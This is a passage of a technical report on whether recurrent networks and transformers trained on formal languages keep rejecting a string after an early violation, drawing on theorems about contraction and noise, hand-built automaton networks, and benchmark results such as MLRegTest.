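Random strings would quickly expose the fault in the recogniser in the first row. The one in the fourth row classifies 98.6 per cent of them correctly, although it has no lasting memory of a violation. Longer random strings wouldn't lower its score, because the extra text brings new violations as well as more time for the memory of earlier ones to fade. Sun and colleagues tested every string of up to nine symbols. Such a test is certain to include any string within that length that reveals a leak, but it misses leaks that take ten symbols to develop.

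Experiments confirm that random illegal strings can overstate how well a network has learned a language. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with an added memory cell, on the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Mean accuracy on strings of 41 to 500 symbols was 99.28 per cent with random illegal strings, but 74.35 per cent with near-legal ones such as aⁿ⁻¹bⁿ⁺¹cⁿ. When they left the recurrent weights at their random initial values and trained only the final classifier, the LSTMs still averaged 93.14 per cent with the random strings. These results don't isolate leaks, because the near-legal strings also replaced the random ones in training, and a network that miscounts would fail on them without ever having entered a rejecting region. But they do show how little a network needs to learn to score above 90 per cent on random strings.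 For regular languages, *MLRegTest* (2023) keeps random and adversarial test sets separate.

The strings most likely to expose a leak have one early violation followed by a long continuation that would be legal on its own, but the choice of continuation also matters. Three a's after "bbb" are enough to make the leaky one-unit network accept. If "ababab" follows "bbb" instead, the network's state never rises above 0.1, and it keeps rejecting no matter how many times "ab" repeats.

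## When can a neural network have a closed rejecting region at all?

A single neuron shows what keeps a rejecting region closed and what opens it. Suppose the neuron feeds its output back to itself, a low state s means "illegal", and each input symbol adds its own push u:

s′ = g(8(s − 0.5) + u).

The number 8 is the feedback weight, which determines how firmly the neuron holds its value. (All figures for this neuron are original arithmetic, not published results.)

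Let the language be all strings over x, y and z that contain no x. The symbol x has a push of −6, which sends any state to 0.12 or below, and y has a push of 0. The push of z can vary.

When the neuron reads y, it has fixed points at 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, which are states that the map sends to themselves. States below 0.5 move towards 0.02 and states above it move towards 0.98, so y preserves either answer. After an x and a few y's, the neuron is therefore at about 0.02.

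A positive push raises the low fixed point and lowers the middle one until they meet and disappear. To see when that happens, solve the fixed-point equation for the push:

u = ln(s/(1 − s)) − 8s + 4.

For states below 0.5, the right-hand side peaks at s = 0.146, where it equals 1.066. A symbol with a larger push has no low fixed point, so every state climbs to the accepting side if the symbol repeats often enough. How long that takes depends on the size of the push:

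| Push of z | Effect of repeated z's on a state of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | settles at 0.099 and never leaks |
| 1.1 | leaks at the 26th z |
| 1.5 | leaks at the 6th z |
| 2.0 | leaks at the 3rd z |

With a push of 1.5, successive z's move the state through 0.088, 0.142, 0.204, 0.295, 0.466 and 0.773. The first five values are all correct rejections. The state falls back to 0.02 if y's follow the fifth z, but rises to 0.98 if they follow the sixth. At 0.98 the neuron wrongly accepts the string, and this state is as stable as the correct rejection at 0.02.

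The climb is slow because the state has to pass the place where the fixed points disappeared. With a push of 1.1, the state moves by less than 0.005 per symbol near 0.146. A leak that takes 26 identical symbols to develop is hard to distinguish from a closed region, and the two pushes, 1.0 and 1.1, are almost the same.

If no symbol has a push above 1, the interval from 0 to 0.2 is closed, because even its upper end moves to at most 0.198.

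The same test explains why one of the two "no bb" networks in the first section is sound and the other is leaky. Both have a feedback weight of 40 on the symbol a, and the largest safe push at that weight is 15.3. In the form used here, the symbol a has a push of 10 in the sound network and 16 in the leaky one.

The largest safe push grows with the feedback weight, from 0.42 at a weight of 6 to 1.07 at 8 and 2.61 at 12. It is zero at a weight of 4. Below 4, the neuron has only one fixed point whatever the push, so it can't have separate stable states for "legal" and "illegal".

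### Maps that forget

The number 4 appears because the slope of g is never more than 1/4. With a feedback weight below 4, the neuron's map brings any two states closer together. A map is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most some fixed factor below 1. Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* that the maps of a recurrent network with small weights and a squashing function like g are contractions. For the basic network of the first section, it is enough that, on each symbol, the absolute values of the feedback weights into each neuron add up to less than 4.

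Suppose two strings differ at the beginning but have the same last r symbols. Let D be the largest possible distance between two states. The network's states on the two strings are at most D apart before these r symbols and at most cʳD apart after them. If the network keeps its final states for legal and illegal strings at least δ apart, it must give both strings the same answer once cʳD is smaller than δ.

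A definite memory machine is one whose answer depends only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r. If D is 1 and δ is 0.1, a contraction factor of 0.5 limits the memory to 4 symbols, a factor of 0.9 to 22, and a factor of 0.99 to 230.

A definite memory machine, whose answer depends only on the last r symbols, can have a rejecting trap state only if its language is finite. If "bb" is a bad prefix, the machine must reject "bb" followed by any string w. When w has at least r symbols, the machine gives the same answer to w alone, so it must reject every string of r or more symbols. The "no bb" language has legal strings of every length, so no definite memory machine recognises it.

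This argument requires the margin δ. A neuron with a feedback weight of 2 and no push is a contraction, but a state below 0.5 stays below 0.5 forever, so in exact arithmetic the neuron has a closed rejecting region. However, the distance to 0.5 at least halves with every symbol, and after about fifty symbols the state is indistinguishable from 0.5 in double-precision arithmetic. Any positive push also destroys the region, because it moves the only fixed point to the accepting side.

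A single contracting symbol can prevent a network from having a closed rejecting region. In "no bb", a run of a's is legal by itself and illegal after "bb". If the map for a is a contraction of the whole state space, both runs converge to the same point, whatever the map for b does. Contraction within the rejecting region is useful, because it pulls the state away from the region's edge. The problem arises when the map also pulls the rejecting and accepting regions together.

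Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what a network must contain to recognise a language correctly even if a small error, such as a rounding error, disturbs every step. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues summarise his result in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*: wherever the minimal automaton has a loop on a symbol, the network's map for that symbol must have an attractor, a set of states that nearby states move towards.

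A trap state loops on every symbol, so the map for each symbol must have an attractor in the rejecting region. The automaton for "no bb" loops on a in both the start state and the trap, so the map for a needs two separate attractors. In the leaky network from the first section, that map has only one, on the accepting side. The automaton loops on b only in the trap, so one attractor is enough for b.

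Training usually has to create these attractors, because networks commonly start with small weights. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer describe how such a network, even before training, behaves like a machine with a finite memory of recent symbols. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that its states already form meaningful clusters then. Such a cluster groups strings with similar endings, so it can look like a state of an automaton, but it cannot hold a rejection permanently.

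Leaving the small-weight region can also mean losing a guarantee about learning. Hammer and Tiňo proved that networks with a fixed contraction factor are "probably approximately correct" learnable, which means that with enough random examples, a low training error very probably means a low error on new strings from the same source, whatever that source is. Recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee if their inputs and arithmetic can be arbitrarily precise. The networks that the guarantee covers can't hold an early rejection for ever with a fixed margin.

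### Noise that can carry the state anywhere

Large weights prevent this kind of forgetting, but some kinds of noise bring it back. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* (1998), Maass and Sontag studied networks in which Gaussian noise disturbs every neuron's input at every step. No such network gives the right answer every time, so they required only that, for some fixed ε above zero, the network accept every legal string with probability at least ½ + ε and every illegal string with probability at most ½ − ε.

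They proved that no network of this kind can recognise the strings of 0s and 1s that begin with 0. The automaton for that language enters a trap if the first symbol is 1 and a permanently accepting state if it is 0, so it only has to store one bit. The result holds for any number of neurons and any weights, even if the designer can also choose the noise strength.

By their theorem, the languages that remain possible are exactly those consisting of a finite set E₁ of strings, together with all strings that end in a member of another finite set E₂. For example, "ends with 0" has this form, but "begins with 0" does not. An infinite language with a trap state cannot have this form. If E₂ had a member, appending it to a bad prefix would give a legal string, so E₂ must be empty, which leaves only the finite set E₁.

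The theorem needs noise, Gaussian or not, that can carry the network from every state, on every symbol, into one common region, with a probability density that never falls below some fixed positive value there. Each step then has at least some fixed chance c of drawing the next state from the same distribution whatever the previous state was, and a state drawn this way doesn't depend on anything that came before.

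The chance of no erasure in r steps is at most (1 − c)ʳ. Once this is below 2ε, two strings with the same last r symbols have acceptance probabilities less than 2ε apart, too close for one string to be legal and the other illegal. This is the contraction argument again, except that the noise pulls together probability distributions over states instead of the states themselves.

For example, if a two-state memory records whether a string began with 0 or 1, and noise flips it with probability 0.001 at each symbol, the memory is right with probability ½ + ½ · 0.998ⁿ after n symbols. That is 91 per cent after 100 symbols and 57 per cent after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards 50 per cent.

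The theorem holds however small c is, but in practice the size of c matters a great deal. In the one-neuron example, noise in the neuron's input must exceed 3.84 to move the state from 0.02 past 0.5 in one step on y. This happens about once in 16,000 steps if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about once in 10¹⁴ steps if the standard deviation is 0.5. Several smaller disturbances in a row can also move the state past 0.5, so the true rates are higher.

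Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2004), in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, extended the theorem to such gradual escapes. Their version requires only that, after some fixed number of symbols, the probability distributions from any two starting states overlap by at least a fixed amount, so the noise need not be able to reach a common region in one step. A system with this property recognises only definite languages, those in which the last r symbols decide whether a string is accepted.

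### Noise with a limit

The outcome is different if the noise can't carry the state out of its region. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1996), Maass and Orponen considered noise that moves each neuron's value by at most η. They proved that for every regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton recognises, some recurrent network never makes an error under such noise for some η above zero. This includes languages whose automata have a trap state, such as "no bb" and "begins with 0".

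This is possible in the one-neuron example because the map moves states far enough inside the region to leave room for noise. On y, the neuron sends every state from 0 to 0.28 to a value of at most 0.147. Adding noise of up to 0.13 keeps the state below 0.28, so the interval remains closed. For a symbol with push u, the largest tolerable noise is (1.066 − u)/8, so a symbol that pushes towards acceptance leaves less room.

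Limiting the noise keeps a rejecting region closed only if the limit is low enough that the disturbances can't carry the neuron out of it, even when they add up. If the limit is above 0.133, a run of disturbances in the same direction can carry the neuron out on y, and over a long run of y's its memory then fades as it does under Gaussian noise.

Maass and Orponen also proved that a noisy system with a bounded set of states recognises only regular languages, under a mild continuity condition on the noise. Casey had claimed this for bounded noise and perfect reliability, but Maass and Orponen found that his proof was wrong. He assumed that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many separate pieces with nonempty interiors, but the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many, such as the intervals from 1/(2i + 1) to 1/(2i) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. By their account, he also assumed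 that the network accepts a regular language, which is what he needed to prove. That second assumption doesn't affect the result about loops and attractors, which concerns such networks anyway.

The palindromes in the 1993 experiment aren't a regular language, but these theorems don't settle whether a network like the one used there can recognise them. The theorems all describe systems with a bounded set of states, and the stack in that experiment had no maximum length.

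The theorem about Gaussian noise also has little bearing on an ordinary network running on a digital computer, where the disturbances come mainly from rounding. Rounding errors have a maximum size, and the same calculation normally produces the same error every time. If parallel hardware adds numbers in a different order, the result can vary, but usually only in the last few digits. For numbers between 0 and 1 in single precision, a rounding error is less than one ten-millionth, whereas the neuron in the example tolerates a disturbance of 0.13 on y. Rounding therefore doesn't rule out a lasting trap if the region has some margin at its edge.

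The theorem also can't explain the leaks of 1993, because that network had no random noise in its rule for the next state. It leaked even when rounding removed small disturbances, because the transitions themselves were wrong.

Finally, the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length. A noisy network that forgets once in a billion steps on average fails its standard, but it would still handle strings of a thousand symbols almost perfectly. (Adding noise on purpose during training is a separate matter, since the noise is absent when the finished network runs.)

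### Building a closed region by hand

Building a network that never leaks is easy if its neurons jump directly between 0 and 1. According to Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), the early work on finite-state machines in neural networks used such units. Their values can't drift, but their jumps have no useful slope for gradient descent. With a smooth function such as g, every neuron that should be 0 is slightly above 0, and these small errors feed into the next step.

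In 1996 Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to keep the errors under control for any finite automaton. Their network has one neuron for each state of the automaton and one more for the answer. Exactly one state neuron should be high at any time. The designer chooses a single number H, the weight strength, and sets the weights as follows:

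1. If a symbol takes the automaton from state j to state i, neuron j excites neuron i with weight H on that symbol.
2. If the symbol takes the automaton out of state j, neuron j also inhibits itself with weight −H.
3. Neuron j excites the answer neuron with weight H if the symbol leads from state j to an accepting state, and otherwise inhibits it with weight −H.
4. Every neuron has a bias of −H/2, and all other weights are zero.

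Each neuron then computes h(x) = g(H(x − ½)), where x is the sum of its input signals, with inhibitory signals counted as negative. If H is 8 and a neuron receives only its own signal, it is the same neuron as the one at the start of the section on the symbol y.

For the three-state "no bb" automaton, the rules give:

| Neuron | New value on a | New value on b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | h(s₀ + s₁) | h(−s₀) |
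| s₁ (last symbol was b) | h(−s₁) | h(s₀ − s₁) |
| s₂ (trap) | h(s₂) | h(s₁ + s₂) |

With H = 8, this network provably never leaks. Suppose one neuron is at 0.95 or above and the other two are at 0.05 or below. A neuron that should become high receives at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so its new value is at least 0.96. A neuron that should become low receives at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so its new value is at most 0.04. For every state and symbol, the new values are therefore strictly within the assumed bounds, so the same argument applies to the next step.

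The states with s₂ high and the other two low therefore form a closed region. The answer neuron stays close to 0 there, so the network rejects, and it enters the region as soon as a second b arrives. (This example is original arithmetic based on the published rules.)

Larger automata need a larger H, because more low signals can add up. Omlin and Giles analyse a worst case in which every neuron receives low signals from n others. Let p be an upper bound on the low signals and q a lower bound on the high one. From one step to the next, the bounds change by

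p′ = h(np) and q′ = h(q − p),

starting from p = 0 and q = 1. If H is too small, p has no low fixed point to settle at. It climbs to a high value, as the state of the single neuron did when the push was too strong, and the network loses track of the automaton's state.

Omlin and Giles prove that the network keeps its states apart on strings of any length if three conditions hold. Write p⁻ for the low stable fixed point of p, q⁺ for the high stable fixed point of q, and p⁰ and q⁰ for the unstable fixed points between each pair of stable ones. The conditions are:

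1. p⁻ < (1/n)(½ + p⁰/H).
2. q⁺ > ½ + p⁻ + q⁰/H.
3. H is large enough for both maps to have two stable fixed points.

The first two conditions require the low signals to be weak enough and the high signal to be strong enough. A further result adds a requirement that also makes the answer neuron correct.

For most automata, n can be much smaller than the number of states. What matters is the largest number of states that a single symbol sends to the same place. The published formula gives these minimum values of H for p to have a low fixed point:

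| States that one symbol sends to the same place | Minimum H |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 |

A trap state often has more incoming arrows than any other state, since many different errors lead to it. In a language with a strict format, a given symbol may be wrong in nearly every state. The neuron for the trap then receives many low signals while the string is still legal, and if H is too small, they may switch it on. The network would then have entered a false trap, meaning that it is in the rejecting region while the string can still become legal. To make a trap secure, a designer therefore has to guard against mistaken entries as well as exits.

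Omlin and Giles tested the construction on a randomly generated automaton with 100 states and two symbols. They built networks with values of H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and ran each one on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. Performance improved sharply between H = 5 and H = 6, and the network made no errors when H was above 6.3. They also cite experiments in which an H of about 6 was enough for random automata of any size.

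These values are lower than the worst case suggests, partly because a low signal doesn't keep growing in practice. Whenever no transition on the current symbol leads to a neuron's state, the neuron falls back to a very low value.

The test is weaker evidence about traps than the proof. Omlin and Giles don't report whether the automaton had a trap state. If the generator chose each arrow's target independently and uniformly, the expected number of states with both arrows leading back to themselves would be only 0.01. Testing on random strings can also miss leaks, as the previous section showed. The guarantee for trap states rests on the theorem, which covers every finite automaton and every string.

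Omlin and Giles call the result "only a proof of existence" and don't claim that training can find such a network.

### Which loops training makes stable

Tiňo and colleagues studied that problem in 1995. They trained a network with two state neurons on a machine with four states, A to D. Each symbol b moves the machine from A to B, B to C, or C to D, and a leaves every state unchanged. No input leads out of D, which they call a "trap" state, although the machine doesn't reject there. The machine outputs a number from 1 to 4, so an observer can tell which state the network is imitating.

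The training strings contained at most five a's in a row, and the trained network reproduced them perfectly. But its map for the symbol a had only two attractors, one for A and one for D. The network followed the loop at B for eight a's before its state drifted to D, and the loop at C for ten before its state drifted to A.

The network classified the training strings correctly because its states for B and C lay close to the border between the two attractors, where states move slowly at first. The single neuron's slow climb has a similar effect, since its state doesn't move far enough within five symbols to change the answer.

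Tiňo and colleagues also tracked the attractors during training. The map for *a* started with one attractor. A second appeared in epoch 59, and there were three from epoch 138 to epoch 321. Further training removed the third in epoch 322, and there were still only two when training ended.

They then trained a network with three state neurons on the same machine. The network developed four attractors, one for each loop, and generalised correctly to longer strings. A third experiment used a machine with seven states and a network with six state neurons. After 53 epochs the network did well on short strings, but four of its seven loops on the symbol *a* failed, after 5, 8, 27 and 40 repetitions. Two of those states ended up at an attractor that didn't correspond to any state of the machine.

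Only some of the loops in these experiments resemble a trap, and the one state without exits, D, kept its attractor. The failures therefore don't show how often training leaves a rejecting region open. The networks' small size may also have contributed to the failures. Omlin and Giles's construction would use five neurons for the four-state machine and eight for the seven-state one, more than either of the failing networks had.

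## Do later networks also forget an early violation?

Some later networks accept strings that an early error has made permanently illegal, but three large comparisons published between 2019 and 2024 don't show how often a leak is the cause. All three trained small networks from scratch on artificial languages. Unlike the printed traces of 1993, none of them followed a network's answer symbol by symbol after a bad prefix. They also predate the large language models of 2026, so they can't show how those models behave.

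Direct evidence of a leak requires seeing the network reject a string after the bad prefix and accept the same string later. Accuracy on whole strings is only indirect evidence, because it also falls when the network never enters its rejecting region on an illegal string or rejects a legal one.

### Hidden states and automaton states

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked inside the networks for their comparison in *Representing Formal Languages*. They generated about 500 regular languages at random and trained a recurrent network on each, typically with 1,000 strings, half of them legal. They capped the string length, at 20 symbols in one example. They made illegal strings from legal ones, either by swapping pairs of characters until the result was illegal or by shuffling all the characters. They tested only recurrent networks and didn't compare the accuracy of different architectures.

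Michalenko and colleagues asked whether a simple function, a decoder, could recover the state of the minimal automaton from the network's internal state. A linear decoder did as well as more complicated ones, but neither kind was very accurate at telling all the automaton's states apart, and accuracy fell as the automata grew, up to 14 states. Accuracy rose when certain states were treated as one. The researchers therefore merged states two at a time, each time choosing the pair that helped the decoder most, and found that a few mergers were usually enough for accurate decoding.

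In a language of simple email addresses, for example, two automaton states each read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. The decoder couldn't separate the network's states for these two places. Michalenko and colleagues think the network very likely learned the pattern once and reused it wherever it occurred.

Such a merger would matter a great deal if it involved the trap. Merging states can only add strings to a language, and a trap merged with a live state gains that state's outgoing transitions. A similar overlap occurred in the 1993 network after its leak on "acabc", when its rounded state matched one from a legal string.

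Michalenko and colleagues report no merger with a trap, but their leading example could hardly have revealed one. Its legal strings consist of an optional run of three or more digits from 4 to 6, then a 3, then at least one more digit from 4 to 6. They describe the automaton as having six states. The strings that can still become legal already need six:

1. nothing read yet
2. one digit from 4 to 6
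3. two such digits
4. three or more such digits
5. the 3 has just arrived
6. at least one digit has followed the 3

The trap would be a seventh. They don't explain which state they assigned to an illegal string after its fatal symbol.

One of Michalenko and colleagues' measures could detect leaks directly. It decodes an automaton state from the network, advances the automaton one step, and checks whether the network's next state decodes to the same result. On steps that start in the trap after a bad prefix, the share of disagreements would be the leak rate. But they average over all steps of all strings, so the score can be high even if the trap leaks.

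### Test pairs one edit apart

*MLRegTest* covers more languages but evaluates only final answers. The benchmark contains 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 symbols. Each language has training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, all 20 to 29 symbols long and half of them illegal. Strings in the short test sets have the same lengths, and those in the long test sets have 31 to 50 symbols.

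Half of the test sets draw legal and illegal strings at random. The others, called adversarial, pair each legal string with an illegal one that is a single edit away, meaning one inserted, deleted or replaced symbol. The experiments compared three recurrent architectures with the transformer, which looks back over the whole string instead of carrying a state from symbol to symbol. One of the recurrent three was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM. Mean accuracy over all languages and training sizes was as follows, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

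| Network | Short, random | Long, random | Short, adversarial | Long, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |

At least 330 of the languages have a trap state, because they are defined entirely by prohibitions and a string that violates one stays rejected however it continues. Some of these languages forbid certain symbols from being next to each other, as "no bb" does. Others forbid certain symbols from appearing in a particular order, even with gaps between them. The rest forbid certain symbols from being neighbours once all unimportant symbols are skipped.

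Another 330 languages are their exact opposites. A string becomes legal for good as soon as it contains one of the listed patterns, so these languages have no trap. Their data sets contain the same strings with the labels reversed. Accuracy was nearly identical across the three pairs of classes:

| Kind of pattern | Pattern forbidden | Pattern required |
|---|---|---|
| neighbouring symbols | 86.2% | 85.5% |
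| symbols in order, with gaps | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| neighbours after skipping | 83.9% | 83.2% |

*MLRegTest* presents this comparison as a check on the experimental set-up, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The comparison is also relevant to trap states, because the networks handled permanent rejection about as well as permanent acceptance. This suggests that the hard part is detecting and remembering an event, whether it leads to acceptance or rejection.

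The drop of about 15 points from random to adversarial strings does not measure forgetting, as one language in the benchmark shows. It consists of the strings over 64 symbols that never contain "aa". A recogniser that ignored order and rejected any string with two or more a's would classify every illegal string correctly. It would also be right on about 95 per cent of random legal strings of length 25, because few of them contain more than one a. Its accuracy on random strings would therefore be about 97 per cent.

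In an adversarial pair, the legal string usually has an a at the spot where one edit would create "aa". In about 30 per cent of cases it has another a somewhere else, and the recogniser wrongly rejects it. Accuracy falls to about 85 per cent. (These figures are this report's own calculations.) This 12-point drop involves no leaks, because no continuation can reduce the number of a's. All the recogniser's errors are false rejections.

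Slow leaks also have little time to develop in the benchmark. If a violation falls at a random place in a long test string, only about 20 symbols follow it on average. Between the short and long adversarial sets, the simple recurrent network lost 5 points and the transformer lost 7, while the GRU lost none. Slow leaks could explain these losses, but so could false rejections that become more common with length.

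The GRU's lead doesn't depend on traps either. It did best in all 16 classes, including one whose languages have no trap because membership depends only on counting symbols in cycles, as with strings that have an even number of b's. The GRU was also the smallest network, with 13,000 to 15,000 trainable parameters against more than a million for the transformer.

### Holding a rejection for 500 symbols

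Butoi and colleagues used much longer test strings. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers on 18 languages. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. For each language, the 10,000 training strings had at most 40 symbols, and the 5,010 test strings had up to 500. About half the strings were illegal. Half of the illegal strings were random, and the rest were legal strings with a few random edits, most often one.

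Of the 18 languages, 14 have prefixes that meet the definition of a bad prefix. The table shows three of these languages and, for comparison, two in which every illegal string can still become legal. The first figure in each cell is the mean of ten training runs with the training objective that gave the best mean. The figure in brackets is the best of 40 other runs, which Butoi and colleagues validated on strings of up to 80 symbols.

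| Language | Bad prefixes? | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| begins with 1 | yes | 98% (100%) | 80% (100%) | 94% (100%) |
| 01 repeated | yes | 72% (86%) | 97% (100%) | 97% (100%) |
| balanced brackets, two types, depth at most 3 | yes | 70% (82%) | 95% (100%) | 91% (98%) |
| same first and last symbol | no | 99% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 83% (100%) |
| odd number of 1s | no | 56% (60%) | 71% (100%) | 90% (100%) |

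The scores don't separate languages with traps from those without. The transformer did well on "begins with 1", which has a trap, and worst on "odd number of 1s", which doesn't.

"Begins with 1" is the cleanest test of memory. A string that begins with 0 is illegal from its first symbol, and nothing later can break the rule again. Even random illegal strings therefore contain exactly one violation, so repeated violations can't mask a leak as they do for "no bb". In the longest test strings, the network had to remember that violation for 499 symbols. Every architecture had at least one run whose accuracy on these strings rounded to 100 per cent.

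The simple recurrent network averaged 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Six perfect runs and four at chance would give almost exactly these figures. If that happened, the four failures could be leaks, or those networks may never have learned to store the first symbol.

The results for "same first and last symbol" make the second explanation more plausible, because this language also requires a network to remember the first symbol until the end. When trained only on the final label, with validation strings of up to 40 symbols, no simple recurrent network exceeded 52 per cent on the long test. The one with the lowest validation error reached only 55 per cent on its own training strings. When next-symbol prediction and language modelling were both added as training tasks, the mean rose to 60 per cent and the best run reached 100 per cent. The mean and spread match two perfect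 runs and eight at chance. Each network seems either to have failed to learn to remember the first symbol or to have learned to remember it for 500 symbols, which fits the difficulty that Bengio and colleagues described in 1994.

The test strings for the language "01 repeated" also include violations in the middle. Replacing one symbol of a long legal string breaks the alternation at that point, but the symbols after it alternate correctly to the end, so nothing in them would push a network that had forgotten the violation back into rejecting. The published sampling rules imply that about 100 of the 5,010 test strings have a single replaced symbol with at least 100 symbols after it (this report's calculation).

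For each of the four training objectives and both validation sets, the simple recurrent network with the lowest validation error scored 100.0 per cent on this language, which after rounding allows at most two errors. These networks must therefore have kept rejecting nearly all of the roughly 100 strings until the end. This is good evidence that trained recurrent networks can hold a rejection for hundreds of symbols, although it doesn't prove that their rejecting regions are closed.

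Other runs did less well. One LSTM correctly classified every training and validation string, all at most 40 symbols long, but only 86.4 per cent of the long test strings. It may have gradually lost track of early violations and accepted illegal strings, or it may have begun to reject legal strings once they became too long. The published scores don't separate these two kinds of error.

For some languages, Butoi and colleagues inspected the strings on which the networks did worst. In one of these languages, each string lists moves around a five-position cycle and ends with a digit giving the final position. All three architectures reached only about 93 per cent accuracy because they accepted strings with the wrong final digit. This error is in the last symbol, so no later symbol could cause a leak from the rejecting state.

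Other mistakes look more like forgetting. In binary addition, the transformer accepted some strings with extra plus, times or equals signs, whereas the recurrent networks erred only on strings with the right format and the wrong sum. In a task with square roots, the simple recurrent network sometimes accepted strings with an invalid format. A second equals sign makes a string invalid wherever it appears, so some of these strings contained a bad prefix well before the end. But nobody recorded whether the networks rejected them at first.

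### A verdict without a state

A transformer computes each answer from all the symbols read so far, rather than carrying a single state from one symbol to the next, so it has no rejecting region. Closure therefore has to be restated as a condition on its answers: the transformer must answer "illegal" to uv for every bad prefix u and every continuation v. The counterpart of a leak is a reversal, in which the transformer rejects a string that begins with a bad prefix but then accepts an extension of that string.

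This condition is harder to check than closure in a recurrent network. A transformer's next answer can depend on the entire string, so checking single steps is not enough.

A transformer finds earlier information through attention. It gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. It then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Suppose the rule is "no bb", an earlier layer has marked the second b of each "bb", and a marked position scores 5 points higher than every other. In a string of n symbols with one violation, the weight on that violation is

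w = e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1).

Each additional symbol takes a little weight away from the violation, even if its own score is low. The last column shows how large the score advantage would have to be to keep half the weight on the violation. (All figures for this example are original arithmetic.)

| Symbols in the string | Weight with an advantage of 5 | Advantage needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
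| 40 | 0.79 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |

If the transformer rejects whenever marked positions hold at least half the weight, it correctly rejects a string of "bb" followed by a's up to a length of 149 symbols, but wrongly accepts it at 150. Training strings of up to 40 symbols would not reveal the problem, because the violation still has 79 per cent of the weight at 40 symbols.

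Long random strings would hide the forgetting of an early violation, just as they hide leaks in recurrent networks, because about a quarter of their positions complete a "bb". Together, these positions hold about 98 per cent of the weight at any string length.

A rejection can last despite dilution. The advantage needed grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a moderately larger advantage covers much longer strings. If the advantage grows faster than that, for example as twice the logarithm of the length, the weight on the violation approaches 1. The transformer could also reject at a lower weight, and a threshold of 0.1 would preserve the rejection up to 1,336 symbols. In exact arithmetic any weight above zero would be enough, but a fixed advantage with a fixed threshold above zero always fails at some length. A fixed margin limited the memory of contracting recurrent networks in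 the same way.

The results on "begins with 1" show that trained transformers can use a single symbol across 500 positions. In that language the decisive symbol is always the first one. In "01 repeated" and the bracket language, the violation can be anywhere, and the transformer's mean accuracy drops to 72 and 70 per cent respectively.

Butoi and colleagues relate such differences to sensitivity, which is how easily a change to one symbol changes the correct answer. They cite theoretical work by Hahn (2020) and others on why highly sensitive languages are hard for transformers. "Odd number of 1s" is an extreme case because changing any symbol changes the answer, whereas "Begins with 1" is sensitive only to its first symbol.

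A trap doesn't determine how sensitive a language is. Most strings over 0 and 1 are far from repetitions of "01", so changing one symbol rarely makes them legal. But changing any symbol of a legal string makes it illegal. Butoi and colleagues count "01 repeated" as highly sensitive on their data because half of the strings in it are legal.

They also measured errors on a separate set of 50 illegal strings for this language and for the brackets. The transformers did worst on strings only one or two edits away from a legal one, although these had been common in training. The overall scores for "01 repeated" are compatible with this. A recogniser that accepted every edited string and got everything else right would score about 75 per cent, close to the transformer's mean of 72. The best transformer misclassified 14 per cent of the test strings, and about 12.5 per cent of the test strings had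 a single edit. These matches are only suggestive, because the errors may include rejected legal strings.

For "01 repeated", transformers were clearly less accurate on longer strings. Butoi and colleagues selected transformers using validation strings of up to 80 symbols. The selected transformers scored 96 to 98 per cent on those strings, but between 59 and 85 per cent on test strings of up to 500 symbols.

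Dilution could explain the decline, but so could at least two other factors. These transformers receive a numerical code for each position, and they were never trained on the codes for positions beyond the 40th. Butoi and colleagues cite earlier studies that reach different conclusions about how much the choice of code matters. The training data for this language were also unusually repetitive. Only 21 legal strings have 40 symbols or fewer, so about 5,000 legal training examples were copies of those 21. A transformer could fit them without learning a rule that holds for longer strings.

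Across the 18 languages, Butoi and colleagues found that the networks' error usually stayed stable as the test strings grew longer. Dilution should make the error rise, so this result counts against it as the main cause. They also cite a 2021 construction by Yao and colleagues which shows that a transformer can recognise brackets of limited depth, so the networks may fail on brackets because training doesn't find a solution, not because the architecture rules one out.

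Butoi and colleagues report only the answer at the end of each string, but these transformers could supply the missing direct evidence without retraining. The computation at each position depends only on the symbols up to that point, so the unit that gives the final answer could also give an answer after every earlier symbol. Counting how often "illegal" changes to "legal" after a bad prefix would separate reversals from violations that the transformer never detected.

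## How can a leak be found?

The most direct way to look for a leak is to feed a network a bad prefix, keep adding symbols, and watch whether the network leaves its rejecting region. A leak found this way is certain. A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because a longer or different continuation might still get out. Ruling leaks out takes an argument that covers every continuation at once, which is easy for a network with a small, finite number of states and hard for one whose state varies continuously. (All figures for one-unit networks in this section are original arithmetic.)

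### Testing continuations of bad prefixes

To run such a test, the tester must know the language well enough to write down some bad prefixes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Feed the network a bad prefix, check that it has entered its rejecting region, and store its state.
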